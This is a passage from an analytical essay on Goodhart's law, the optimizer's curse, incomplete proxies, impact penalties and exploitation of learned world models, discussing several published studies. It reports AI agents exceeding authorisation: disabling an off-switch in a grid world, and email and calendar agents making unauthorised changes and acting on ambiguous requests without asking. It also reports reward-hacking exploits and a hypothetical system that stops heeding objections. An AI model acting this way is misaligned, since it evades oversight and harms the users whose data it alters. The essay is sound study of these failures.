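so the route with the lower estimate is the better choice. In such cases the uncorrected maximum is both overstated and wrong. The same problem arises in judging people, as Denrell and Liu (2012) argue in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*.

Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an online essay on AI alignment, gives a more extreme example. Five actions are worth $10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. Another five are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. About nine times in ten, the highest estimate belongs to one of the bad actions, and it is typically near $96. With a prior mean of $0 and a prior standard deviation of $20, the correction shrinks that $96 to less than $4 but barely changes an estimate of $12 for a good action,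 so the good action ranks higher.

The correction depends on accurate inputs. If the analyst mistakenly records the $100 standard deviation as $2, the estimate of $96 shrinks only to about $95, and the bad action is chosen again. Arbital objects to the Bayesian remedy for this reason, since a search over a very large space tends to find whatever flaws the prior or the variance estimates contain. Ben-Haim asks the more basic question of where the analyst is supposed to get these distributions.

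### When more selection still helps

So far the true values have been fixed. Now suppose that they vary across options with a standard normal distribution, and that each score is the true value plus an independent standard normal error. Value and error contribute equally to the variance of the scores, so an option's true value is on average half its score.

The best of 100 options scores about 3.5 and is worth about 1.8, while the best of 10,000 scores about 5.4 and is worth about 2.7. The larger search therefore yields a better option, even though the overstatement grows from 1.8 to 2.7 and the regret from about 0.7 to about 1.1. The regret grows because the larger set contains better options that the search misses. A larger error variance would reduce the gain from each further round of selection but would never turn it into a loss. If the error variance were 9, the expected value would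 be a tenth of the score, so a higher score would still mean a higher expected value.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, instead study the correlation between score and value among the selected options. They prove that in the normal case this correlation falls towards zero as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly. With equal variances, it is about 0.71 among all options and about 0.30 among the top 1 percent. It falls mainly because the selected options have such similar scores. Picking the highest score is still the best policy, although someone who studied only the top 1 percent might conclude that the score had stopped working.

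### Rare, large errors

The shape of the error distribution can reverse this result. Suppose values are still standard normal, but 999 scores in 1,000 are exactly right and the other one is too high by 1,000. Almost every estimate is now more accurate than before, but any option that scores above 500 has an inflated score. Such options are worth 0 on average, the same as an option picked at random.

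The table compares the average worth of the highest-scoring option under three kinds of error. In the last column, the rare errors are spread evenly between 1,000 and 2,000 instead of all being equal.

| Options compared | Standard normal error | Rare error of exactly 1,000 | Rare error of 1,000 to 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 0.0 |

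With 100 options, there is a 90 percent chance that no score contains a rare error, so the rare errors do less harm than the ordinary ones. With 10,000 options, about ten scores contain a rare error. If those errors differ in size, the option with the largest one is chosen regardless of its true value. If they are all exactly 1,000, they don't affect the ranking among those ten, so the chosen option is the best of about ten random options, which is why the middle column starts to recover.

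In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens found a similar reversal among people or firms that must perform well to survive. In their model, performance is skill plus noise, and skill is unrelated to risk-taking. The survivors' average skill can still rise at first and then fall as selection continues.

### Theorems about very high scores

Several papers study what happens as the score becomes arbitrarily high. They average the true values of all options that score above a threshold, rather than taking only the highest-scoring option, and let the threshold rise. The limit of this average depends on the tails of the distributions of true value and error, meaning how quickly very large values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Wealth and city sizes are familiar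 examples, whereas the normal distribution is light-tailed.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves one theorem for each kind of error. Both theorems assume that the score is V + X, where the value V has a finite mean and the error X is independent of V.

In the heavy-tailed case, X must be subexponential. This means that the chance that two independent errors add up to more than x approaches twice the chance that one of them exceeds x on its own, so a very large total almost always comes from one very large error. V must also have a tail lighter than X's by a sufficient margin. For some p above 1, t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) must go to zero. Under these conditions,

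E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞.

As selection for high scores gets stronger, the selected options eventually become no better than the average option, because very high scores come almost entirely from large errors. An error that large is nearly as likely to accompany a poor option as a good one.

In the light-tailed case, P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) must go to zero as t grows, so errors above t + 1 become increasingly rare compared with errors above t. If V also has no upper limit, the average value of the selected options grows without limit as the threshold rises.

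The heavy-tailed outcome, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic, is no worse than picking at random from the original options. For a language model that already behaves acceptably, that would mean wasted training, but it would be dangerous if the typical original option is dangerous.

The theorems also don't determine what happens at any particular threshold. In the example with rare errors of exactly 1,000, the options that score above 2 are worth 2.3 on average, but those that score above 4 are worth only 0.13. Above 1,003, the average is 3.3, and it grows without limit as the threshold rises further. An error with an upper bound is formally light-tailed, so the reassuring result holds in the limit, but only beyond a long range of scores in which selection achieves almost nothing. Kwa and colleagues recognise this problem. They note that a model with a finite input length can give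 only finitely many scores, and they call errors "effectively" heavy-tailed if a heavy-tailed distribution describes them well over the range that exists.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also assume independence in most of their theorems. In several of them, the goal is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the error is exponentially distributed, the value of the selected options rises to a plateau, after which a higher score neither raises nor lowers it. With an average error of 0.1, the plateau is at about 0.9.

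If the error follows a power law, the average value of the selected options rises and then falls back to the average of all options as the selection threshold rises. While it is falling, score and value are negatively correlated among the selected options, because a power-law error that exceeds a high level tends to exceed it by an amount proportional to that level. Suppose errors of at least x exceed x by x/3 on average, and the threshold is 13. An option worth 0 needs an error of at least 13, so if it passes, it scores 13 + 13/3 ≈ 17.3 on average. An option worth 1 needs an error of at least 12, so if it passes, its average score is lower, at 13 + 12/3 = 17, even though it is worth more.

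When the goal and the error both follow power laws, the one with the heavier tail dominates the highest estimates. If the error has the lighter tail, the correlation among the top options approaches 1, which is better than in the normal case.

From these results, El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb for how selective to be. If the correlation between score and value is ρ, it may be counterproductive to keep a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1). A correlation of 0.99 would justify keeping the top 14 percent but not the top 10, and keeping only the top 1 percent would require 0.99995. The rule is too strict to apply generally. When errors are independent and normal, selection never becomes counterproductive, even at a correlation of 0.71. In one of their own cases, where the goal follows a power law, the harm begins only at around the top one in four million, a far smaller fraction than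 the rule's limit. A correlation measured across all options contains very little information about the tails, so no rule that uses only the correlation can be right in general.

### Errors that depend on the true value

Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions. A proxy is often accurate for ordinary options but inaccurate for unusual ones, which may be worse than average. For instance, if a proxy omits an attribute, its error depends on the option and does not average out.

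Even when errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of value, the average value of high-scoring options can stop growing as the score threshold rises. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which values are standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 for options worth between −1 and 1 and zero for all others. A very high score then almost always belongs to a mediocre option with a large positive error, since excellent options have no error to raise their scores. The paper gives the limiting average value as 0, but it is 1, because options worth nearly 1 need slightly less error than other mediocre options to reach the threshold, and this difference matters more as the threshold rises. Either limit is finite. If every option had the larger error, average value would be a fifth of the score and would grow without limit, so scoring the best options more accurately makes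 selection worse in this example.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the goal is never above 0 and can be arbitrarily negative. At every level of the goal, the error averages zero and has the same variance, but its tail is slightly heavier when the goal is worse. The highest scores come from the region with the heaviest tail, so the average value of the selected options goes to minus infinity. Checking only the mean and variance of the errors would not reveal the problem.

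Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, classify what can happen as the score rises:

| Outcome | Correlation among the top scores | Average value of the selected options |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Approaches zero | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Not specified | Stays below some level short of the maximum |
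| Strong | Not specified | Approaches its minimum |

The earlier paper by El-Mhamdi and Hoang used "weak" for correlations near zero and "strong" for correlations below zero. Their power-law case was strong by that definition but is only weak by the definition used here, because the value returns to its average rather than falling to its minimum.

Majka and El-Mhamdi then work out the case in which goal and error are jointly normal but correlated. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. For a high threshold m, the average value of the options that exceed it is approximately

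(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m.

This is the slope of an ordinary regression of the goal on the score, which is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the score. The formula holds when the score equals the goal plus the error. At one point the paper instead defines the goal as the score plus the error, which would reverse the sign of c.

The paper concludes that the outcome in this case remains benign despite dependence. That is true under its assumption that a is greater than b, but it can fail otherwise. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the slope is −0.5/2 = −0.25, so a score of 4 goes with an average value of −1, and more selection steadily lowers that average. However, this proxy already had a correlation of −0.35 with the goal over all options, and anyone who compared the two on a modest sample would probably have noticed. When score and goal are jointly normal, more selection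 always helps provided that a + c is positive, which only requires that they are positively correlated to begin with.

Swapping the two variances gives a = 4, b = 1 and a slope of 2.5/2 = 1.25, so options that score 4 now have an average value of 5. This reverses the optimizer's curse, and the winner's value is on average higher than its score, because the error is usually negative when the goal is high.

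In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case, the error is heavy-tailed and the goal is always positive, with a mean of 1. Large errors occur mostly when the goal is close to 0, so selection pushes the goal towards its minimum, and the outcome is strong. They emphasise that the goal falls faster when the tail is lighter. At a threshold of 100, the average goal is about one ten-thousandth with one tail and one millionth with a lighter one.

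The same threshold is much harder to reach when the tail is lighter, which makes this comparison less surprising. The difference disappears when the thresholds are equally selective. Among the top one in a million options, the average goal value is about one millionth with either tail. The case is good evidence that dependence can make an ineffective proxy harmful, but weaker evidence that light tails are themselves dangerous.

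A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows how such dependence might arise. An algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The score assumes less drift than occurs. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the correlation between the score and the user's real satisfaction was 0.8. The highest satisfaction any version achieved was 56,539, but the version with the highest score achieved only 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say the model is too simple to be compelling evidence about real systems. But it shows that a deterministic mistake about one parameter can produce a heavy-tailed error, even without measurement noise.

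### Goodhart's Curse

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, coined the name Goodhart's Curse for the combination of the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law. As Arbital presents his argument, an agent maximising a proxy will in effect seek out the places where the proxy overstates the true value. The agent needs no hostile intent, because high scores are more common in those places. A more capable agent searches a larger space and so finds larger errors. Yudkowsky infers that strong optimisation is liable to turn small mistakes in defining an objective into very large ones.

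The normal case exposes a gap in this argument. Going from 100 options to 10,000 selects for larger errors, as he predicts, but it selects for value just as strongly. According to Arbital, nobody has convincingly stated the exact conditions for the curse, and the researcher Scott Garrabrant observed that the highest score is still the best choice when score and value are jointly normal and positively correlated. The later theorems give part of the answer. Larger errors cancel the benefit of selection when they are more likely than equally large values, and they make selection harmful when they tend to come with low values.

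Yudkowsky's argument is stronger against designers who rely on the agent's uncertainty to protect them. Suppose they tell an AI system to treat its score as an uncertain estimate of human values, which they define by a formula that refers to the human brain. While the system has little information about brains, it acts cautiously and treats people's objections as evidence. Later it learns enough to work out that the formula favours giving everyone heroin. The system is now certain, so it no longer treats objections as evidence. Shrinking estimates towards a prior corrects for errors that the system assigns some probability to, but not for a mistake in the definition of what it is estimating.

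By contrast, Stuart Armstrong argues in *When Goodharting is optimal* that pursuing only one uncertain objective can be the right decision. Suppose a hospital's courier robot can make ten trips. There is a 60 percent chance that the hospital values only ward deliveries and a 40 percent chance that it values only desk deliveries. If each useful trip is worth 1, ten ward trips are worth 6 on average, while an even split is worth 5. The robot should therefore go only to the ward, even though it has a 40 percent chance of achieving nothing.

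The answer changes if each extra useful delivery is worth less than the one before. If the value is the square root of the number of useful trips, ten ward trips are worth about 1.9 on average, and seven ward trips with three desk trips are worth about 2.3. The robot should now hedge, and ordinary expected-value maximisation will lead it to do so without any special restraint, as long as the probabilities and values are right.

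These positions are compatible because they concern different kinds of ignorance. The calculation for the courier works because the true objective is one of the two listed. If the hospital cares about something else, such as quiet corridors at night, both the bold plan and the hedged one may do badly, and neither calculation would show this.

### The tails of real reward models

Developers often train language models on the scores of a reward model, which is trained to predict which outputs people prefer. Kwa and colleagues tested whether the errors of two reward models have heavy tails. One was a small model based on Pythia 1.4B, and the other was Starling 7B-alpha, which has about 7 billion parameters.

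Kwa and colleagues used the Pythia and Starling reward models to score 30,000 random strings of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, and looked at how the scores were distributed. They also had Starling score 16,000 strings generated by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia scores on random strings and the Starling scores on generated text looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random strings included an outlier that might indicate a heavy tail, but another statistical test was consistent with a light one. They give more weight to the generated text because it's closer to what a reward model judges in training.

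Random samples rarely reach the extremes, so the researchers also searched for strings that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best string had a reward of about 2.2, compared with an average of about 0.3 for Llama's ordinary output. That is still far below the huge rewards that the heavy-tailed theorem describes, and Llama would almost never produce that string.

The results are mildly reassuring about these two models. They describe the tail of the score, because measuring the tail of the error would require knowing the true value of each output. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed score makes light-tailed errors likely, since only a heavy-tailed value could offset a heavy-tailed error and hide it. A sample of 16,000 also has a 98 percent chance of missing an error that occurs once in a million outputs, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible strings.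 Both models are small by 2026 standards, so the measurements are weak evidence about the reward models behind current systems.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that when developers optimise hard against a small reward model, the true quality of the outputs eventually falls while the score continues to rise. Light-tailed errors that were independent of quality would not cause this. The reward models in that experiment may have had heavier tails than the two that Kwa and colleagues tested, but they think it more likely that the errors depend on quality, because people may also dislike the features that earn an undeserved high score.

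## Consequences that the score or the model leaves out

When a score leaves out something that people value, its errors all favour the actions that sacrifice it, whereas random errors make some scores too high and others too low. In the hospital example, route C blocks an emergency door, and the engineers could leave this out of either the score or the software's floor plan. If the floor plan shows the door but the score counts only deliveries, the software predicts the blockage but deducts nothing for it. If the score deducts 6 for a blocked door but the floor plan omits the door, the software predicts no blockage and again deducts nothing. With route D closed, the robot takes route C in both cases. To prevent this, the engineers need both a floor plan that shows the door and a score that deducts something for blocking it.

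### Attributes that the score omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when a proxy covers only some of the things a person values. In its model, the state of the world consists of L numbers called attributes. The intended objective is the person's utility, which rises with every attribute. Higher attributes use more of a shared resource, and only states within a fixed resource limit are feasible, so raising one attribute can require lowering others. Each attribute has a minimum value. A robot receives a proxy that depends on fewer than L attributes and rises with each of those. It then changes the state gradually, staying within the resource limit, until the proxy reaches its highest feasible value or grows without bound.

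For example, the designers of a system that recommends online content value advertising revenue (A), quality of engagement (B), diversity of content (C) and community well-being (D), and the total value is A + B + C + D. Users have limited attention, so A² + B² + C² + D² can be at most 100. The proxy is A + B, because measuring diversity takes a lot of resources and measuring well-being is extremely hard.

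Suppose every floor is 0, and the system uses all the available attention and keeps A and B equal at a level x. If C and D are equal to each other, each is √(50 − x²), and the total value is 2x + 2√(50 − x²).

| x | Proxy (A + B) | Omitted attributes (C + D) | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.4 | 12.8 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 7.07 | 14.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

If the system starts at x = 3, optimising the proxy increases the total value at first. By x = 6.4 that gain is gone, and beyond that the total value is lower than at the start. The proxy rises throughout. Anyone who tested the system between x = 3 and x = 5 would have seen the proxy and the total value rise together.

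In their first theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's changes settle at some state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its minimum there. If diversity were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed attention to increase revenue. That would raise the proxy, so the robot's changes could not have settled.

Reducing an omitted attribute to its lowest value does not always cause a large loss. If revenue and engagement were each worth ten times as much per unit as diversity and well-being, the robot would still reduce diversity and well-being to 0. But the result would be worth 141.4, compared with 142.1 for the best possible state.

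The second theorem identifies when the loss can be arbitrarily large. The condition is that, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility at least u is compact. Here that means closed and bounded, so no attribute can go to an extreme in either direction while the state stays in the set. The condition holds if and only if, for every incomplete proxy, every u and every omitted attribute, full optimisation takes utility down to u or below whenever that attribute's floor is low enough.

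Compactness is enough because the feasible states worth at least u then form a closed and bounded set, so one of them has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can lower the omitted attribute a little and raise a scored one, provided the floor is low enough. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state worth at least u, so a robot that fully optimises the proxy must end up in states worth less than u.

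The condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. Suppose a scored attribute a and an omitted attribute d share a budget of 10, so that a + d ≤ 10, and that either can be negative, which might represent debt or damage. If returns don't diminish, so that each unit of a is always worth 2 and each unit of d is always worth 1, the robot can keep moving units from d to a forever, and each move leaves the person better off by 1.

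Now suppose that a level s of either attribute is worth 1 − 2^(−s), so each extra unit adds half as much value as the one before, and each unit lost does twice as much harm as the last. An even split is worth about 1.9. If d has a floor of 0, the robot stops at a = 10 and d = 0, which is worth about 1. With a floor of −3 the result is worth about −6, and with a floor of −10, about −1,022. The proxy, the person's values and the optimiser are the same in all three cases, so the losses differ only because of how far the omitted attribute can fall.

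The recommender example does not show an unbounded loss, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that it meets the conditions of the second theorem. Because the budget limits the sum of squares, no feasible state has a utility below −20, and the proxy is highest where utility is 14.1, even if the attributes have no lower limits. Squares also break the assumption that cost rises with every attribute, because raising a negative attribute towards 0 reduces its square. The example does illustrate how utility can rise and then fall while the proxy keeps rising.

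Economists had already studied the same problem in contracts between people. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed employees who divide their effort between tasks their employer can measure and tasks it can't. Strong rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the others, so it can be better to pay a flat wage. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield later compared AI objectives to incomplete contracts, which leave things out because they were overlooked, unenforceable or too expensive to write down. Courts and custom fill some of the gaps in a contract between people, but nothing does this for a proxy unless its designers build it.

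### When the omitted attributes are safe

The theorems depend on competition between the attributes. Suppose revenue (A) and engagement (B) share one budget, A² + B² ≤ 50, while diversity and well-being depend on something else, such as the time of human editors. The system settles at A = B = 5 and gains nothing by lowering diversity or well-being. But the proxy gives it no reason to preserve them either, so it would take a slightly quicker way to raise revenue even if that destroyed diversity.

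An omitted attribute can even benefit from optimisation if it is a by-product of a scored one. Suppose that well-being uses no attention and always equals the quality of engagement. Then D = x, the budget is A² + B² + C² ≤ 100, and the total value is 3x + √(100 − 2x²). The total value starts at 18.1 when x = 3, peaks at 23.5 when x is about 6.4, and falls to 21.2 when x = 7.07. Full optimisation still goes past the peak and reduces diversity to 0, but it leaves the designers better off than at the start.

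That result lasts only as long as the link between engagement and well-being. Well-being might rise with engagement while people are mostly talking to friends, then fall once the system promotes arguments because they hold attention longer. Competition is also more likely when optimisation is extreme. A mild increase in revenue may not reduce diversity, but an activity that uses enough time, space and energy leaves less for almost everything else.

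### Repairs and what they require

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two changes to their model restore a guarantee of improvement. In one, the robot must keep every omitted attribute at its starting level, and the designers set the proxy equal to the person's full utility with the omitted attributes at those levels. The proxy then equals the person's utility in every state the robot can reach, so any gain in the proxy is also a gain in utility.

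The guaranteed gain may be zero. In the recommender example at x = 3, diversity and well-being use 82 of the budget's 100 units. The other 18 produce the most when revenue and engagement are equal, and they already are, so the total stays at 18.8, although 20 is possible. A more serious difficulty is that the robot has to hold constant many attributes that nobody has listed.

The other change lets a person replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. This is not enough by itself, because a robot could destroy diversity between checks while raising revenue only slightly. If the person plans for the worst case, the best choice is to switch the robot off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers omitted attributes only as far as gains in the proxy require.

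The person must then choose which attributes to score. An attribute's sensitivity is the extra utility from raising it slightly, divided by the extra cost. If the proxy consists of the most sensitive attributes, any small, efficient step that raises the proxy also raises utility, because it moves resources to attributes where they add more utility. In the recommender example, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At x = 3, this is 0.17 for revenue and engagement and 0.08 for the other two, so A + B is the right proxy. At x = 5, all four have a sensitivity of 0.1, and the person should stop the system there because total utility is at its maximum of 20.

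This repair requires the person to know the sensitivities and to be able to score any attribute the proxy needs to include. In the example, the designers left out well-being because they could hardly measure it. The person must also check before the system has moved far, and the system must not interfere with the checks. Even then, progress can stall. If the proxy can include only two attributes and the system is at A = B = C = 3 and D = 8.5, three attributes tie for the highest sensitivity, so the guarantee no longer applies, even though the total is only 17.5.

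Combining the two repairs solves this problem. At each interval the person scores only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the others fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process converges to the best possible state, but it requires everything that each repair requires.

### Penalties for side effects

Some researchers have tried to limit a robot's effects on omitted attributes without listing those attributes. They subtract an impact penalty from the reward, based on how far the robot has moved the world from a reference state, called the baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives two examples of what such a penalty should do. A robot crossing a room should walk around a vase, because breaking it saves only a little time. A robot making an omelette should still break the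 eggs, because the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty, whereas a strict ban on irreversible changes would stop the robot from making one.

A simple penalty would depend only on whether the robot can return to the baseline. But a robot that has broken one vase can't return, so it has already incurred the maximum penalty and has no reason to spare the next hundred. Krakovna and colleagues instead measure how many other states the robot has made harder to reach. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x, which is 1 if the robot can certainly get there and may be lower if the journey takes longer. If s is the current state and s′ is the baseline, the penalty is proportional to

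(1/N) × Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0),

where N is the number of states and the sum covers every state y. This measure is called relative reachability.

If a room has ten vases and a state records only which ones are intact, breaking one vase puts half of all the states out of reach, so the measure is 0.5. Breaking a second raises it to 0.75, and breaking all ten raises it to 0.999. The measure grows with the damage, as Krakovna and colleagues intended. But the tenth vase adds less than 0.001, so a robot that has already broken nine has almost no reason to avoid breaking the last.

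*Conservative Agency*, by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), replaces reachability with the ability to pursue other goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of auxiliary rewards that have nothing to do with the task. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the highest discounted return on auxiliary reward i that the agent could earn after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The agent's reward for the action becomes

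R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Breaking expensive factory equipment, for example, would reduce the returns on every auxiliary reward that involves using it. Turner and colleagues argue that preserving the ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will often preserve the ability to pursue the right one, even if nobody knows what it is.

They tested the method in five small grid worlds. In four, the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding one side effect per world: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off-switch, or stopping a pallet on its way to a person. In the fifth, it had to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt without putting it back afterwards. The agent earned 1 for completing the task. If it caused the side effect, the researchers deducted 2 from its final score, a penalty the agent could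 not observe. By default, they used 30 auxiliary rewards, each assigning random values to the states, and averaged performance over 50 trials.

As few as five random rewards steered the agent away from side effects. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. That is plausible in a small grid, where a crate stuck in a corner affects a large share of the states. It is less clear elsewhere, because random rewards treat every state as equally likely to matter. A change that affects few states receives a small penalty, however much people care about those states.

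The strength of the penalty, λ, also affects whether the agent finishes the task. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can no longer earn auxiliary reward, so the penalty for finishing is exactly λ. With the researchers' default of 0.67, the agent keeps 0.33 of its reward of 1. If λ is above 1, it never finishes the task.

### The choice of baseline

The main objection to impact penalties is that they can create bad incentives, depending on the baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, the robot has a reason to prevent changes that it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi would make it impossible to return to the starting state, so the robot takes the sushi off the belt.

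An alternative is to compare the world with what would have happened if the robot had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the robot leaves it alone. But if the robot's task is to save a vase from falling off the end of a belt, the intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step, because it would have broken without the robot. The robot therefore collects its reward for the rescue and then puts the vase back on the belt to end the deviation.

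Both papers address this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step. The penalty for moving the vase then applies only once, when the robot earns the reward, and the robot gains nothing by putting the vase back. Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of baseline and measure and found that, with either relative reachability or attainable utility, this stepwise baseline avoided the bad incentives they had identified.

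The stepwise comparison misses delayed effects. If the robot puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, doing nothing would no longer save it. The robot therefore has to compare what would happen if it took the action and then stopped with what would happen if it did nothing from the start. Turner and colleagues' learning agent compared only one step ahead, and it failed the off-switch test. They explain that, with a discount of 0.996, disabling the switch raises an auxiliary return by only 1, from 249 to 250, because the agent could still disable the switch one step later. Comparing an active agent with one that has shut down gives a difference of 250.

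Even with accurate predictions, a stepwise baseline can discourage a robot from undoing its own damage. Suppose the hospital's robot gets past a trolley by pushing it in front of the emergency door. At the next step, doing nothing leaves the trolley there, so moving it back counts as a further change, and attainable utility preservation penalises changes in either direction. A baseline in which the robot had never acted would reward it for clearing the door, but the same baseline makes the other robot return the vase to the belt. The right choice depends on whether the original change was a side effect or the purpose of the task, and the penalty doesn't contain that information.

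### Side effects of language-model agents

Language-model agents that handle email and calendars cause more ordinary side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test of 11 models on 201 office tasks. For each task, the researchers specified which changes the user had authorised. For example, an agent asked to move one meeting in a weekly series is not authorised to cancel the series. A program compared every change the agent made with the authorised ones, and separately checked whether the agent had done what the user asked.

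The agents achieved the goal in 89.2 percent of runs and made an unauthorised change in 15.2 percent. Of the runs that achieved the goal, 12.8 percent included an unauthorised change, but this figure overstates how often agents finish a job and do damage along the way. In 45 of the tasks the request was ambiguous. For example, two emails might fit the description of the one the user wanted to forward. The agent was supposed to ask before doing anything, so these tasks had no goal to achieve, and the program counted every run of them as a success. In the other 156 tasks, 4.1 percent of the successful runs included an unauthorised change.

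The agents were instructed to ask about ambiguous requests, but they acted without asking in 38.8 percent of those runs. Unauthorised changes were about twice as common when the relevant items were linked, such as a series of meetings or a customer's email and a related support ticket. The researchers call this an association because they did not vary the links alone.

Models with similar success rates differed greatly in their side effects. DeepSeek V3.2 achieved the goal in 87.6 percent of runs and made unauthorised changes in 23.9 percent, compared with 88.1 and 7.5 percent for GPT-5.4. The test did not measure how harmful the changes were, so an unnecessary comment on a ticket counted the same as an email to the wrong customer. Newer models may behave differently.

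These results don't show which of the two failures caused each mistake. An agent that moves a meeting may not know that the calendar will notify people outside the company, or it may know and disregard this. Telling agents more about their tools helps only when they lack knowledge. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a widely used interface, the Model Context Protocol, that lets developers label a tool as read-only or destructive, but the labels are only advisory. The paper also describes a guard called POLAR that blocks actions that are hard to reverse. Such a guard works even if the agent disregards side effects, but it would not stop an agent from making many small, reversible changes that nobody wanted.

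### Plans that exploit errors in the model

A planner uses a model of the world to predict the return from each plan, then picks the plan with the highest prediction. Like any search for a high score, this favours plans that the model overrates. Unlike random estimation errors, the model's errors are the same in every run, so averaging a thousand simulations would not remove them.

The cartwheeling robot mentioned earlier is a well-known example. Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to control Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that earns reward for forward speed. Each agent learned a model of the simulator and used it to plan. The researchers tuned the learning settings with an automatic search, and some of the tuned agents learned to cartwheel continuously, which was far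 faster than running. The best agents earned returns of around 50,000, and returns after tuning were up to ten times those from settings chosen by human experts. In some runs, the agent moved so fast that the simulator failed with a numerical overflow. Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning*, quote the simulator's log, which contains a warning about a "huge value" and an unstable simulation.

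This failure came from a flaw in MuJoCo, the simulator that stands in for real physics. Zhang and colleagues say it had a bug that allowed speed to increase to infinity. The agents' learned model did not cause the failure, since it predicted the simulator well enough for the agents to find the cartwheel. The cartwheel may be physically possible, in which case it is partly a failure of the score, which rewarded speed however the agents achieved it. Nobody built the robot, so we don't know how much of the extra speed a real one would gain.

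Less persistent training sometimes avoided the problem. One version of the tuning method reset agents to an earlier checkpoint when their performance dropped. When the researchers used it to tune the planner's settings, the agents learned to run fast but never to cartwheel. Agents have to stumble and fall before they learn to roll, and this version reset them when they stumbled.

*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) gives an example in which the learned model was at fault. Kieto trained a policy entirely inside a learned model of a computer game in which two teams of five heroes fight over towers, then tested the policy in the real game against an existing program. The model predicted about the right number of fallen towers on the games used to train it, but 1.79 times the true number on the final policy's games.

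Without further safeguards, training repeatedly collapsed. In two runs, the policy reached about 30 wins in 60 real games, then fell to between zero and eight within four to six updates. No measure inside the model tracked the decline. In the real games, kills and deaths fell along with wins because the policy was learning to avoid fights. The model predicted too much reward for collecting experience safely, and the declared reward also penalised deaths, so avoiding fights appeared to earn more reward.

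Kieto retrained the model on the policy's latest real games, after which it predicted 1.16 times the true number of fallen towers, down from 1.79. In a controlled comparison, he trained the same starting policy in each version of the model. It won 49.0 percent of its real games after training in the old model and 58.2 percent after training in the retrained one. Retraining alone did not prevent the collapse, since both runs that collapsed already included it. Training became stable after Kieto removed the penalty for deaths and added a penalty for moving away from the policy that had done best in real games. The final policy won 70.2 percent of its games from one side of the map and none from the other.

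Kieto ran the full process only once in each version, against one opponent. The figure of 1.79 comes from games played by the final policy, which had finished its training in the retrained models. It therefore shows that the old model was wrong about unfamiliar play, but not that a policy had learned to exploit those errors. The collapse is better evidence of exploitation, although it also depended on a flaw in the reward.

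Checking a model's average accuracy may not reveal errors that distort its predicted return. *Events, Not Pixels* (2026) compares real video game sequences with those a model predicted for the same player actions. Most of the error in the predicted return came from a few moments when the player earned a reward or the game ended, and the predicted images at those moments did not look unusually wrong. In Seaquest, replacing three predicted steps around a reward with the real ones removed almost all of the error, while replacing three random steps removed little.

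Planning only a short way ahead limits the damage, because errors have less time to build up. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calculates how far ahead is safe. Let δ be the largest error in the probability that the model gives to any set of next states, and suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1. A reversal is larger than 1 if the model prefers one policy by more than 1 while the other is really better by more than 1. No such reversal is possible if the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

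1 + 1/√δ.

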